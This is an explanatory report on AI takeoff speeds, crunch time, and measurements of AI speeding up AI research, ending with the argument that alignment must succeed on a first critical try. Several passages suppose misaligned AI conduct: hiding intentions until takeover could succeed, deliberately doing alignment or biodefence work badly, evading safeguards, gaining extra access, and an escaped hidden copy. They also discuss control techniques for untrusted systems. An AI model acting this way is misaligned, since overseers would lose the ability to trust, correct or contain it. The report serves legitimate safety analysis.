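# Crunch time under slow AI takeoff, and when a system built from changing parts becomes dangerous

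## What slow takeoff, crunch time and "dangerous" mean

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly as useful as a human worker to far beyond one. It may never happen, and people who study AI safety have long disagreed about how fast it would be. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, debated the question on a blog. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with one invention leading to another over decades. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), recounts this history and says that Paul Christiano later took up the gradualist side. Christiano is a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

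Many AI safety plans assume either a short, decisive period near the end of AI development, called crunch time, or a clear moment when a developer tests a finished model and releases it. If AI improves gradually, and companies build their products from several models and tools and replace the parts one at a time, there may be no such period or moment, or it may pass unnoticed. How likely this is depends a good deal on what "slow", "crunch time" and "dangerous" mean, and people use each of these terms in more than one way.

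### Slow takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. As the research group AI Impacts sets out his terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) finds both endpoints hard to define, because it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without naming feats it could perform. She would rather measure AI's effect on the outside world, by asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work.

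Christiano had earlier used a different outside measure, economic output. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The four years have to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, since output will normally double over any four-year interval that contains a one-year doubling. He also required an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year one.

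Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the sharpest economic change on record, and on Bostrom's scale it would probably count as moderate. World output would double in four years, which takes growth of about 19% a year. The International Monetary Fund's October forecast, reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), is for world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. At those rates, output doubles in a little over twenty years. Cotra similarly observes that on what people call the slow view, the world still goes from automated science to something unrecognizable within years.

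Smooth growth, without jumps, can still count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test if it is rapid enough. A simple model shows this. It comes from a comment, evidently by Christiano himself, under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post about his test. Let total output be human output plus AI output, hold human output at 1, and let AI output triple every year. The first one-year doubling of the total then begins when AI output equals human output, because the total goes from 2 to 4 as AI output goes from 1 to 3. Over the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to 1, so the total went from about 1 to 2, and ordinary human growth is enough to carry it past a full doubling. The takeoff is therefore slow, though only just. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output (the total goes from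 1.125 to 2.25). In the four years before that, the economy grew by only an eighth plus its usual few percent a year, so the takeoff is fast.

In real economies, AI and human labour also make each other more productive, which pushes towards the slow result. In the same comment, Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff by the test at 40 to 50%, up from 30% when he wrote the essay, with nearly all of that probability close to the boundary. He adds that the answer could depend on how one values AI's work on AI research relative to its other work. Since he thinks the outcome may be close to the boundary, and the side it falls on could depend on that valuation, the definition should not carry much weight in classifying takeoffs as fast or slow. It is more useful as a description of the world in which the most powerful systems would arrive, one that weaker AI has already changed a great deal.

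Speed and continuity are therefore separate matters. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander illustrates this with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In Tom Davidson's model, which Alexander discusses there, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with clearly superhuman systems within another year. Raemon (2024) argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that takeoff may well finish sooner with smooth progress than with a late jump, because AI would already be speeding up AI development in the early stages. Raemon wanted people to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead, but people still say "slow".

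Technology can also advance smoothly without its consequences being smooth. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky conceded that one can always find some continuous step in the process, but denied that this settles much. The Wright brothers had prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until AI killed everyone, partly because regulation would keep useful but less capable systems out of the economy. Whether or not he is right, economic output is at best an indirect sign of danger. A world could fail Christiano's test, or never reach either doubling, and still be in serious trouble.

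A slow takeoff is one in which AI transforms the economy for some years before the most powerful systems exist. Progress is continuous, at any speed, if there are no large jumps from one system to the next. Either can happen without the other.

### Crunch time

The phrase "crunch time" began as a metaphor about exams. Yudkowsky wrote that the present era in general was crunch time for the whole human species, the last hour of study before the test. Writing on the forum LessWrong in 2021, Eli Tyre kept "crunch time" for the century as a whole and used "final crunch time" for the last few months or years before the arrival of AI that has to be aligned. Readers dropped the "final", which Tyre later regretted, and "crunch time" now usually has the narrower sense.

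Tyre started from a claim he had heard from others, that most of the alignment research that ever gets done will get done in this last stretch. If so, the main job of people working earlier is to equip those working then. He also expected the work itself to change. In 2021 much alignment research was abstract, partly because there were no powerful systems to experiment on. Near the end, researchers would have systems similar in design to the ones that matter and capable enough to fail in realistic ways, so they could run experiments, see what went wrong and build theory from the results. They would also need to be close to the leading developers, or their findings would never get into the systems in use. A reader of the post pointed out that someone has to decide that final crunch time has begun. Unless people settle in advance who decides and on what evidence, arguing about whether to start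 could use up much of the time available.

Two years later, Zach Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* (2023) asked why time might be worth more "shortly before critical models are deployed", as people often assert. Like Tyre, he noted that stronger models help safety research and that it becomes clearer what the critical models will look like. Governments may also have taken notice by then, and developers can take on the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a model safe, only once they have a model to make safe. On the other hand, more people are trying to steer events in more directions, and the world may be changing too quickly for anyone to think clearly. He concluded that late time is roughly worth more than early time, but that the size of the difference is unclear even for particular goals and that much of it depends on whether the people involved realise they are near the end.

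He also asked whether slowing AI early uses up the chance to slow it later. He thought it mostly doesn't, because a policy that slows AI now makes similar policies more likely in the future. The exception is a leading developer's head start, which it can use only once. For instance, a temporary ban on training runs above a certain size lets other developers catch up, which leaves the leader less room to pause when pausing would matter most.

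Tyre was thinking of research labour and Stein-Perlman of the value of an extra month. Rose Hadshar's account, also from 2023, is the most general. It considers all the decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out. These differ in importance and in how easy they are to influence, which depends partly on who is trying. For example, a person two steps from the US president can reach decisions that a student can't. Nobody can influence past decisions. Crunch time is a concentration in how the remaining decisions are distributed over time, with each weighted by its importance and by how open it still is to influence. In other words, it is a period in which unusually important decisions about AI can still be influenced. Identifying such a period would help people decide when to stop building skills and contacts and start using them, and it would give many people a common signal to act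 on.

Nothing guarantees that the distribution has one hump, or any. Hadshar went through several other shapes.

- There might be several concentrations with quieter stretches between them, so that someone who spends everything on the first has nothing left for the next.
- Influence might drain away gradually as people hand more and more over to AI, in which case each year matters a little less than the one before and waiting for the peak is the worst possible plan.
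- The decisive choices might already lie in the past.
- The important period might fall at different times for different people. An official in Washington and an engineer at an AI company could have theirs years apart, even if two engineers at the same company could not.
- A concentrated period might come and go without anybody being confident enough to say so.

Even where there is a single hump, crunch time could be one day in which one actor makes one decision, or five years involving thousands of actors. These cases have little in common, and it is not obvious that one term should cover both.

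Crunch time may arrive without people recognizing it. Hadshar contrasted a world in which a person's confidence that it has arrived jumps from 5% to 65% with one in which it hovers at 48% indefinitely. Only the jump would give anyone a cue. She saw several reasons to expect the second world: the relevant facts may be known only to one company, incentives may distort what people believe, and nobody has agreed beforehand on what the signs would be. Who recognizes crunch time also matters, because a single laboratory can change its own conduct, while a government response probably needs much wider agreement. Ajeya Cotra has since tied the term to AI taking over the work of AI research, which would at least give people something definite to watch for.

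### The train-then-deploy picture

Stein-Perlman's phrase about the time before critical models "are deployed" reflects a common assumption that a developer trains a model, checks it once, and releases it, and that the risk comes at release. This report calls that the train-then-deploy picture. Under this picture, crunch time ends at release, because the last chance to prevent harm is just before it, and a safety team knows what to test and when.

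This description was fair when a product was one model behind a text box. The model stopped changing once the developer finished training it, so testers examined the same model that the public used. It produced only text, so it could cause harm only if a person read the text and acted on it. Release was also when most people got access, so one company's decision did change the situation overnight. That is why histories of the subject give a date for OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022.

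Two things complicate this picture. First, risk may begin before release, because a developer can use a model internally long before the public sees it. In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in which a company has a system improve its own successors internally, and a hidden copy ends up elsewhere on the internet without anyone launching anything. Second, a system can change after release. Many working products are now composite systems, made of one or more models together with tools, memory, permissions and the software that connects them. Their owners can replace or add one part while the rest stays in use (a component swap), so the system running in June may differ from the one tested in January, even if nothing people would call a release has happened in between.

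### What makes a system dangerous

That second strain matters only if danger can change while the model stays the same. It can, because whether an AI system is dangerous depends on at least four things together: what it can do (capability), what it tends to try (inclination), what it can reach (access), and what can stop an attempt from causing harm (safeguards). Inclination can come from the developer's training or a user's instructions. Access covers files, accounts, machines, money and people. Safeguards include monitoring, required human approval, and somebody with the authority and time to switch the system off. A model that could plan a bank fraud does little damage if nobody asks it to and it has no inclination of its own, if it can't reach any accounts, or if a clerk checks every transfer.

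Reviewers can miss more forbidden actions even if the model stays the same. Suppose a coding assistant tries something forbidden in one task out of 100,000, and human reviewers catch 99 of every 100 attempts. A company that gives it 10,000 tasks a day will see an attempt about every ten days and miss one roughly every three years. If the reviewers get tired and catch only 90 in 100, the company will miss one about every hundred days. If they still catch 99 in 100 but the load rises to a million tasks a day, it will miss one about every ten days.

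The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for something close to this in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. They think worries about AGI confuse capability with power. A system's effects on the world depend heavily on the environment people build around it. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose explosions are impossible to miss and have immediate effects. AI has no comparable threshold, and nobody can tell on the day of release whether a system will go on to be transformative. Narayanan repeated the claim in a 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He says his wider framework applies unless there is a discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself.

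His critics would challenge this condition, because the four ingredients may not stay independent. A capable enough system might get itself more access or learn to evade its safeguards, and its capability would then start to determine the other ingredients too. In Yudkowsky's example, a system that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to behave well and wait, while one that can hide everything has reason to act, so a small gain in ability would produce a large change in conduct. Even here, the tipping point depends on how much the operators can see, which is part of the setting. So it seems right to judge whether a system is dangerous in a particular setting, though at some level of capability the setting may stop making much difference.

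### Three separate questions

These distinctions split what seems to be one question into three: whether the important decisions fall in a concentrated period, whether the people living through it would recognise it, and whether a given system becomes dangerous on a particular date.

The answer to all of these questions is yes in one familiar story, in which AI reaches a certain threshold and becomes godlike almost instantly. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across in San Francisco centres on this story. If that happens, the decisive period and the danger both begin at the threshold, and anyone close enough would almost certainly notice, unless the system hid it.

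The answers can also differ. Governments might settle the rules for AI in one hectic year, even though no system in use became dangerous on a particular day. A system might also become dangerous on a definite date, such as the day an administrator gave it permission to move money, during a decade in which important decisions were spread out. People might notice either event as it happened or only much later. An argument for one of these answers is therefore not automatically an argument for the others. For example, a person who expects one failure that nobody could repair afterwards (the first critical try) can hold any view about whether anyone will see it coming.

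## The view that a short decisive period begins when AI takes over AI research

Some people who expect smooth progress still expect a crunch time, which they think will start when AI systems take over the work of designing and training their successors. The systems would then set the pace instead of human researchers, and if each generation speeds up work on the next, very little time may be left. Ajeya Cotra makes the fullest case for this view in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025. She was then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and has since joined METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models.

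### The window and the plan for it

Cotra thinks that if the leading company learns that AI has fully, or almost fully, automated its research, the progress people had expected over the next ten, twenty or thirty years might happen in a year or two, or even six months. The systems at the start of this period may not be very dangerous, but on what she treats as the default path, they are about twelve months away from a superintelligence that nobody can control and that could easily take over. Wiblin, who interviewed her, summarises the gap as "perhaps a year or less".

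She is less sure when the window opens. In the interview she guessed that in the early 2030s AI would outdo the best human experts at any job done remotely from a computer, and that weaker systems would have changed the world a good deal by then. Her forecast is therefore compatible with a slow takeoff that has the short window near its end.

The window matters because AI systems could do an enormous amount of skilled work during it, and Cotra wants society to move as much of that work as possible from building better AI to protecting people from later AI. This would include doing alignment research, finding and patching software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, and detecting new pathogens and developing countermeasures. She would also use AI to help people reason, negotiate and find policies that most of them can accept. She says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have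 some version of this idea in their public safety plans. She defends using AI against the risks of AI by pointing out that people have often used a technology against the problems it created. Cars helped criminals, for example, but they also helped the police, although the police had more than a year to adapt.

Wiblin asked why crunch time matters, since people could use AI for protective work as soon as it is good enough to help. Cotra mostly agreed, but gave two reasons to treat the period separately. First, having little time favours quick projects, so preparations with long lead times have to start earlier. Second, systems that are very good at AI research can make AI better at other things. For example, a developer could use them to build a biodefence model that would have taken too much effort before.

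Cotra says the plan works only if people can see the window coming and it lasts at least six months or so without any drastic slowdown. If a system went from some threshold of generality to superintelligence within days, probably nobody would notice in time. Abilities also have to arrive in a convenient order. She describes AI savants that excel at AI research but are useless at everything else. People would know they were in crunch time, with months left, but would have no AI labour to redirect to other work. The savants might then find a design for a far more general system. She expects a milder version of this problem. AI already helps her friends who do machine-learning research much more than it helps her with grant decisions. Much safety research resembles machine-learning research, so it should benefit early, while policy design and moral philosophy may lag.

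The AI workers may also be untrustworthy. A misaligned system has reason to do alignment research badly, and Cotra thinks much the same is true of biodefence, because the system may want to be able to threaten people with a pathogen later. Checking everything would slow the work down, but if humans stop checking, they give the AIs the power to take control. She is fairly optimistic that "control" techniques, which aim to get useful work from a system without trusting it, will be good enough for the first systems of this kind. If they aren't, she says, slowing down would still help, but humans would have to do the protective work alone.

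### The feedback loop

The argument for a window this short rests on several feedback loops. Cotra recommends Tom Davidson's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, which distinguishes them. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and data, which produce better AI on the same chips. AI can also design better chips and, with robots, build more chips and the factories that make them. The software loop can run first because it needs no new factories. Cotra thinks the physical loops might close within a year or two of AI surpassing experts at computer work.

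Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so a feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. To see when progress accelerates, suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, so that monthly research is proportional to software quality. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

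If *r* is 1, that factor is 1 and doublings arrive at a steady pace. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. If *r* is 2, each takes about 0.71 times as long. A first doubling of six months would then be followed by a second of a little over four months and a third of three. If this pattern continued indefinitely, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about twenty months. Physical limits would end the pattern well before that, but the window would still be short. Anyone who expects Cotra's window is in effect assuming that *r* is above 1 when AI takes over the research and stays there for several doublings. Present data can't show whether this will happen, because people still do so much of the research.

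### How a smooth curve gives a short window

The decisive period can be short even if AI progress has no sudden jump. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI increasingly speeds up research at a fictional company called OpenBrain. His median forecast is that the extra coding work AI lets programmers do in the same time doubles every five months. Starting from 25% extra work, a speed-up of 1.25, the speed-up after *t* months is 1 + 0.25 × 2^(*t*/5).

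| Months from start | Speed-up | Progress in the following year, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25x | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.5x | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2x | 3.6 |
| 15 | 3x | 6.1 |
| 20 | 5x | 11.3 |

The last column is based on the generous assumption that all of AI research speeds up as much as coding does, but it shows how steady growth can produce something like Cotra's window. The year that begins in month 20 contains about seven times as much progress as the year that begins at the start, although the curve is smooth and nothing special happens in month 20.

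For the same reason, the curve doesn't determine when crunch time begins. Two people who agree on every data point could still disagree about whether it starts after 10 months or after 20, if one sets the threshold at a 2x speed-up and the other at 5x. That ten-month difference is most of the window that Cotra thinks people will have.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an R&D Automation Index in September 2026 that uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" such work. By August, Claude led 26% of the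 company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

Anthropic calculated these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records, using its own models for the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. The index also measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of research. If every task Claude leads then waits three days for a person to approve it, the share can rise a lot while research hardly speeds up. That is one reason Cotra would like companies to report the fraction of their code changes that were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI.

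OpenAI's claim is also self-reported. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

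A third kind of evidence is the amount of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, found that if each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output in every standard economic model he tried. He says that this is his own opinion, that colleagues at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

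The argument is weakest in the step from code to research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and every result needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding then took no time, their output would only double, and so would the amount of code they could use. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that extra code can partly replace other work or that much of it adds little. One reply to Kwa describes a team that tests more product ideas than before, and more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often, which is closer to the second case.

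Employees' own estimates are the most dramatic evidence but the least useful. Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain is not the whole company's. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report. It said that the survey had too few respondents and that its own earlier research showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In an older METR trial that Cotra mentions, software developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. That result is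 out of date as a measure of AI, but it is still a good reason to check people's output as well as asking how productive they feel.

### Whether progress has sped up

Anthropic's published estimates of the overall speed-up have risen over the autumn. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate of the speed-up as at least 1.5x in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7x.

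METR published an outside estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, where they interviewed employees and saw data on computing power and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They called this estimate very uncertain and said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

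The main measurement behind this uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

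Other methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The twofold estimate also depends a good deal on unreleased models. thezvi says that if only public models are counted, one can still argue that capabilities jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at the same pace as before.

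Epoch's own index fits that more cautious reading. The best score from any company rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but since September 2024 it has risen fairly steadily, by about 14 points a year. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam also reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. These findings are compatible with METR's, since one company can accelerate internally before the public frontier does, but they leave the case for acceleration resting mostly on one company's private data.

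The cause is also in dispute. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, points out that Epoch's index sped up at least eighteen months before AI coding tools were good enough to help researchers much. He suspects the speed-up is temporary and comes from companies scaling up expensive new training methods from a very low starting level. Epoch AI has compared several explanations of the same kind of data, including separate trends for "reasoning" models (which work through a problem before answering), a line with a single break, and curves that bend upwards throughout. For a year or two, a break caused by a new training method can look much like a bend caused by AI automating research, but only the bend would lead to Cotra's window. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It believes AI's share has grown since, but readers can't check this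 because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

Anthropic's redactions and reports have made the acceleration harder to see from outside. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered exceeding two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. On Kokotajlo's curve, the step from 1.9 to 2 takes less than a month. This difference is too small to matter much in itself, but it determines whether a company reports being above or below its threshold.

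METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November, Cotra went further, writing that the company seemed to have passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, judging by METR's findings and Anthropic's policy.

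AI is still some way from taking over AI research, the event that begins her window. Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, and METR found only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. But forecasters did not expect such fast progress. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and a naive extrapolation from METR's estimate puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, less than a year away.

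Such extrapolations deserve caution, partly because nobody knows exactly where Anthropic is on the curve. METR would not be surprised by a speed-up of 1.3x or one of 3x. If Anthropic's overall progress followed Kokotajlo's curve for coding, those two points would be almost fourteen months apart. Even the narrower confidence interval, 1.5x to 2.8x, would cover about nine months. So with today's best measurement, the uncertainty about the date would be about as long as the window.

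### Compute, experiments and human review as limits

The most common reason to doubt that a short window will follow is that coding is only part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the company's new constraint. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time. If AI made half of the work twelve times as fast and the other half didn't change, the whole would go about 1.85 times as fast, and even an infinite speed-up of that half would only double the overall speed. So even if Anthropic's employees were right about their twelvefold gains on the tasks where they use AI, a company-wide speed-up of around two would be unsurprising.

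Experiments limit AI research more than coding does. Researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and a thousand extra AI researchers sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting. In the model above, this lowers *r*, perhaps below 1. Energy and chip shortages could have a similar effect. According to The Decoder, they feature in the first of three futures that Anthropic has sketched, in which the trend stalls. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, but that is weak evidence against a limit that may take effect only later.

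METR's finding about compute counts somewhat against this objection. If computing power were already a strict limit on research, AI labour could not have contributed much to doubling the pace while compute grew no faster than before. Researchers must be getting more out of each experiment or choosing better ones. It is unclear how far these gains can go. METR saw no important limit in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but Infobae notes that METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

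Human review is a different sort of limit, because a company can remove it whenever it likes. Cotra expects that if progress becomes extremely fast, AI systems will also be doing most of the management, approval and review, since people could not keep up. A developer impatient with the review queue can let one model approve another's work, which speeds up research but removes a safeguard. Human review can therefore keep the window long only if companies leave it in place under pressure.

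### Whether companies would move the labour

Cotra thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that the companies don't carry it out. They say they will use AI to make AI safe, but they haven't said how much of their AI labour they will use for this. Moving a large share to safety could let a competitor overtake them. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might assign 100 of them to safety, which could be more than it ever had before and still far too few given how fast everything else was moving.

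Anthropic has since reported that in one week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research that AI itself was driving, the share was about 12%. The company calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. Both figures are far above the 0.1% in Cotra's example, but 12% is still much less than the large redirection she has in mind. The figures are self-reported and cover a single week. The website Globaia says that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusions on it. If so, no outsider has confirmed the numbers.

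The leading company could also pull further ahead during the window. If companies grow faster as they become more capable, the one that is slightly ahead reaches each higher growth rate first and its lead widens, whereas the ratio between two companies growing at the same constant rate stays fixed. Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of one another at the start of crunch time, and still selling access to their models because competition forces them to. Later, a company with a big enough lead might keep its best systems to itself, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Foundations, universities and others who hope to buy AI labour for protective work may find that the best models are not for sale, or that computing power has become too expensive. Cotra suggested that a funder could hedge by owning chips, or shares in the companies that make them.

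Agreements and laws could ease the pressure, but both look hard to arrange quickly. A contract between companies to spend half their compute on safety would probably conflict with antitrust law. A law requiring this would have to define safety research, and enforcing it would take regulators with far more technical knowledge than those governments now employ. Cotra would also like to stretch the period from one year to ten or twenty. She prefers slow, steady progress to a full pause, because progress could jump when a pause ended. But a company that slows down alone may only change who leads. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. METR's staff were in Anthropic's offices at the time, assessing the company, which was moving about twice as fast as before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions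 in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

Even willing organisations may take too long to act. Wiblin imagined a foundation hesitating for months over whether the early signs were real, afraid of spending billions on a false alarm. Cotra said that a grant at Open Philanthropy usually started with a junior employee and passed through two to four layers of approval, a process unsuited to committing a billion dollars to AI labour in a week. Large companies also find sudden changes hard, so she would like them to steadily raise the share of AI labour that goes to safety as their models improve, leaving them less to shift when the decisive period begins.

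## The view that one failure cannot be repaired, whatever the pace

Cotra's short window exists only if progress speeds up a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that there is a decisive moment at any speed, because if AI keeps improving, there will be a first time when it could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. People can learn a lot from weaker systems before then, but they can't check in advance that the lessons will still hold, and if the lessons are wrong, nobody will be able to correct them. In his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky described this as having to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a failure could not be repaired.

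### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares give the argument at length in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before is the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and After is the period when one AI, or a set of them, could. Developers have to align AI in the Before period, while they can survive their mistakes, and the alignment has to last into After. But in the Before period, an AI that reasons correctly sees that an attempt to take over would fail, so one that wants power may behave just like one that doesn't. In the After period, an attempt could succeed, so the AI has a real choice about whether to make one.

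They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. If he first behaved well as mock dictator of a town, that would tell you little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople are watching and can throw him out.

Developers might try to get around this by fooling a weaker AI into thinking it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only AIs that are easy to fool. Being told that you have a weapon is also different from having built one and knowing exactly how it works. Developers could instead read the AI's internal states to predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That requires a theory of how its mind works and how it will change as it gets smarter or builds successors, and nobody can test the theory in the conditions that matter. Newton's mechanics, for example, passed a huge number of tests but fails near the speed of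 light, and almost the only advance signs were small anomalies, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

If progress is smooth, though, the last safe system and the first dangerous one should be nearly identical, and it is hard to see why lessons from one would fail on the other. The best answer comes from a comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, computer scientist Boaz Barak's response to the book. Suppose misaligned AIs can reliably hide their intentions above a certain level of capability, but can take over only above a much higher one. Researchers can then recognise and study misaligned AIs only below the lower level, but their methods have to work all the way up to the higher one. Slow progress gives them more time between the two levels, but the difference in capability is just as large. AIs that are bad at hiding their intentions may also differ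 in important ways from those that are good at it.

This answer assumes that misaligned AIs would hide and wait. Barak thinks such tendencies would show up in earlier models, so people would learn enough from weaker systems. But even some people much more hopeful than Yudkowsky think the transition from AI systems less powerful than humans to more powerful ones matters. Dario Amodei, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, expects problems to be particularly likely at that point, because the systems can then do many more things, including hiding their actions.

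### Why a slow approach does not remove the gap

In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict where AI development will end up, but don't claim to know what path it will follow or how long it will take. AI research might start to speed itself up within six months, or an insight it needs might take six years to arrive and another six to mature. Either way, they say, AI keeps improving and gaining power, while humans can't improve themselves indefinitely to keep up.

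Yudkowsky and Soares expect some gradual changes to have sharp effects, and *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 0.99 new ones, then after 1,000 generations only about one neutron is left for every 23,000 at the start. If each leads to 1.01, there are about 21,000 times as many as at the start. A little more uranium makes the difference, and the underlying physics is the same. But Yudkowsky and Soares say their case doesn't depend on such thresholds, which matter mainly because they could leave people less time to react.

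Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He uses three historical cases to show that a gradual process can still end in a failure that nobody can repair.

- NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years, and its engineers had made sure they could update its software by radio. In 1982 an update meant to help its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers couldn't undo the mistake.
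- The Mars Observer probe went silent in 1993, three days before it should have entered orbit. The likeliest explanation is that fuel and oxidizer leaked through a valve, built up in the feed lines over eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced those eleven months.
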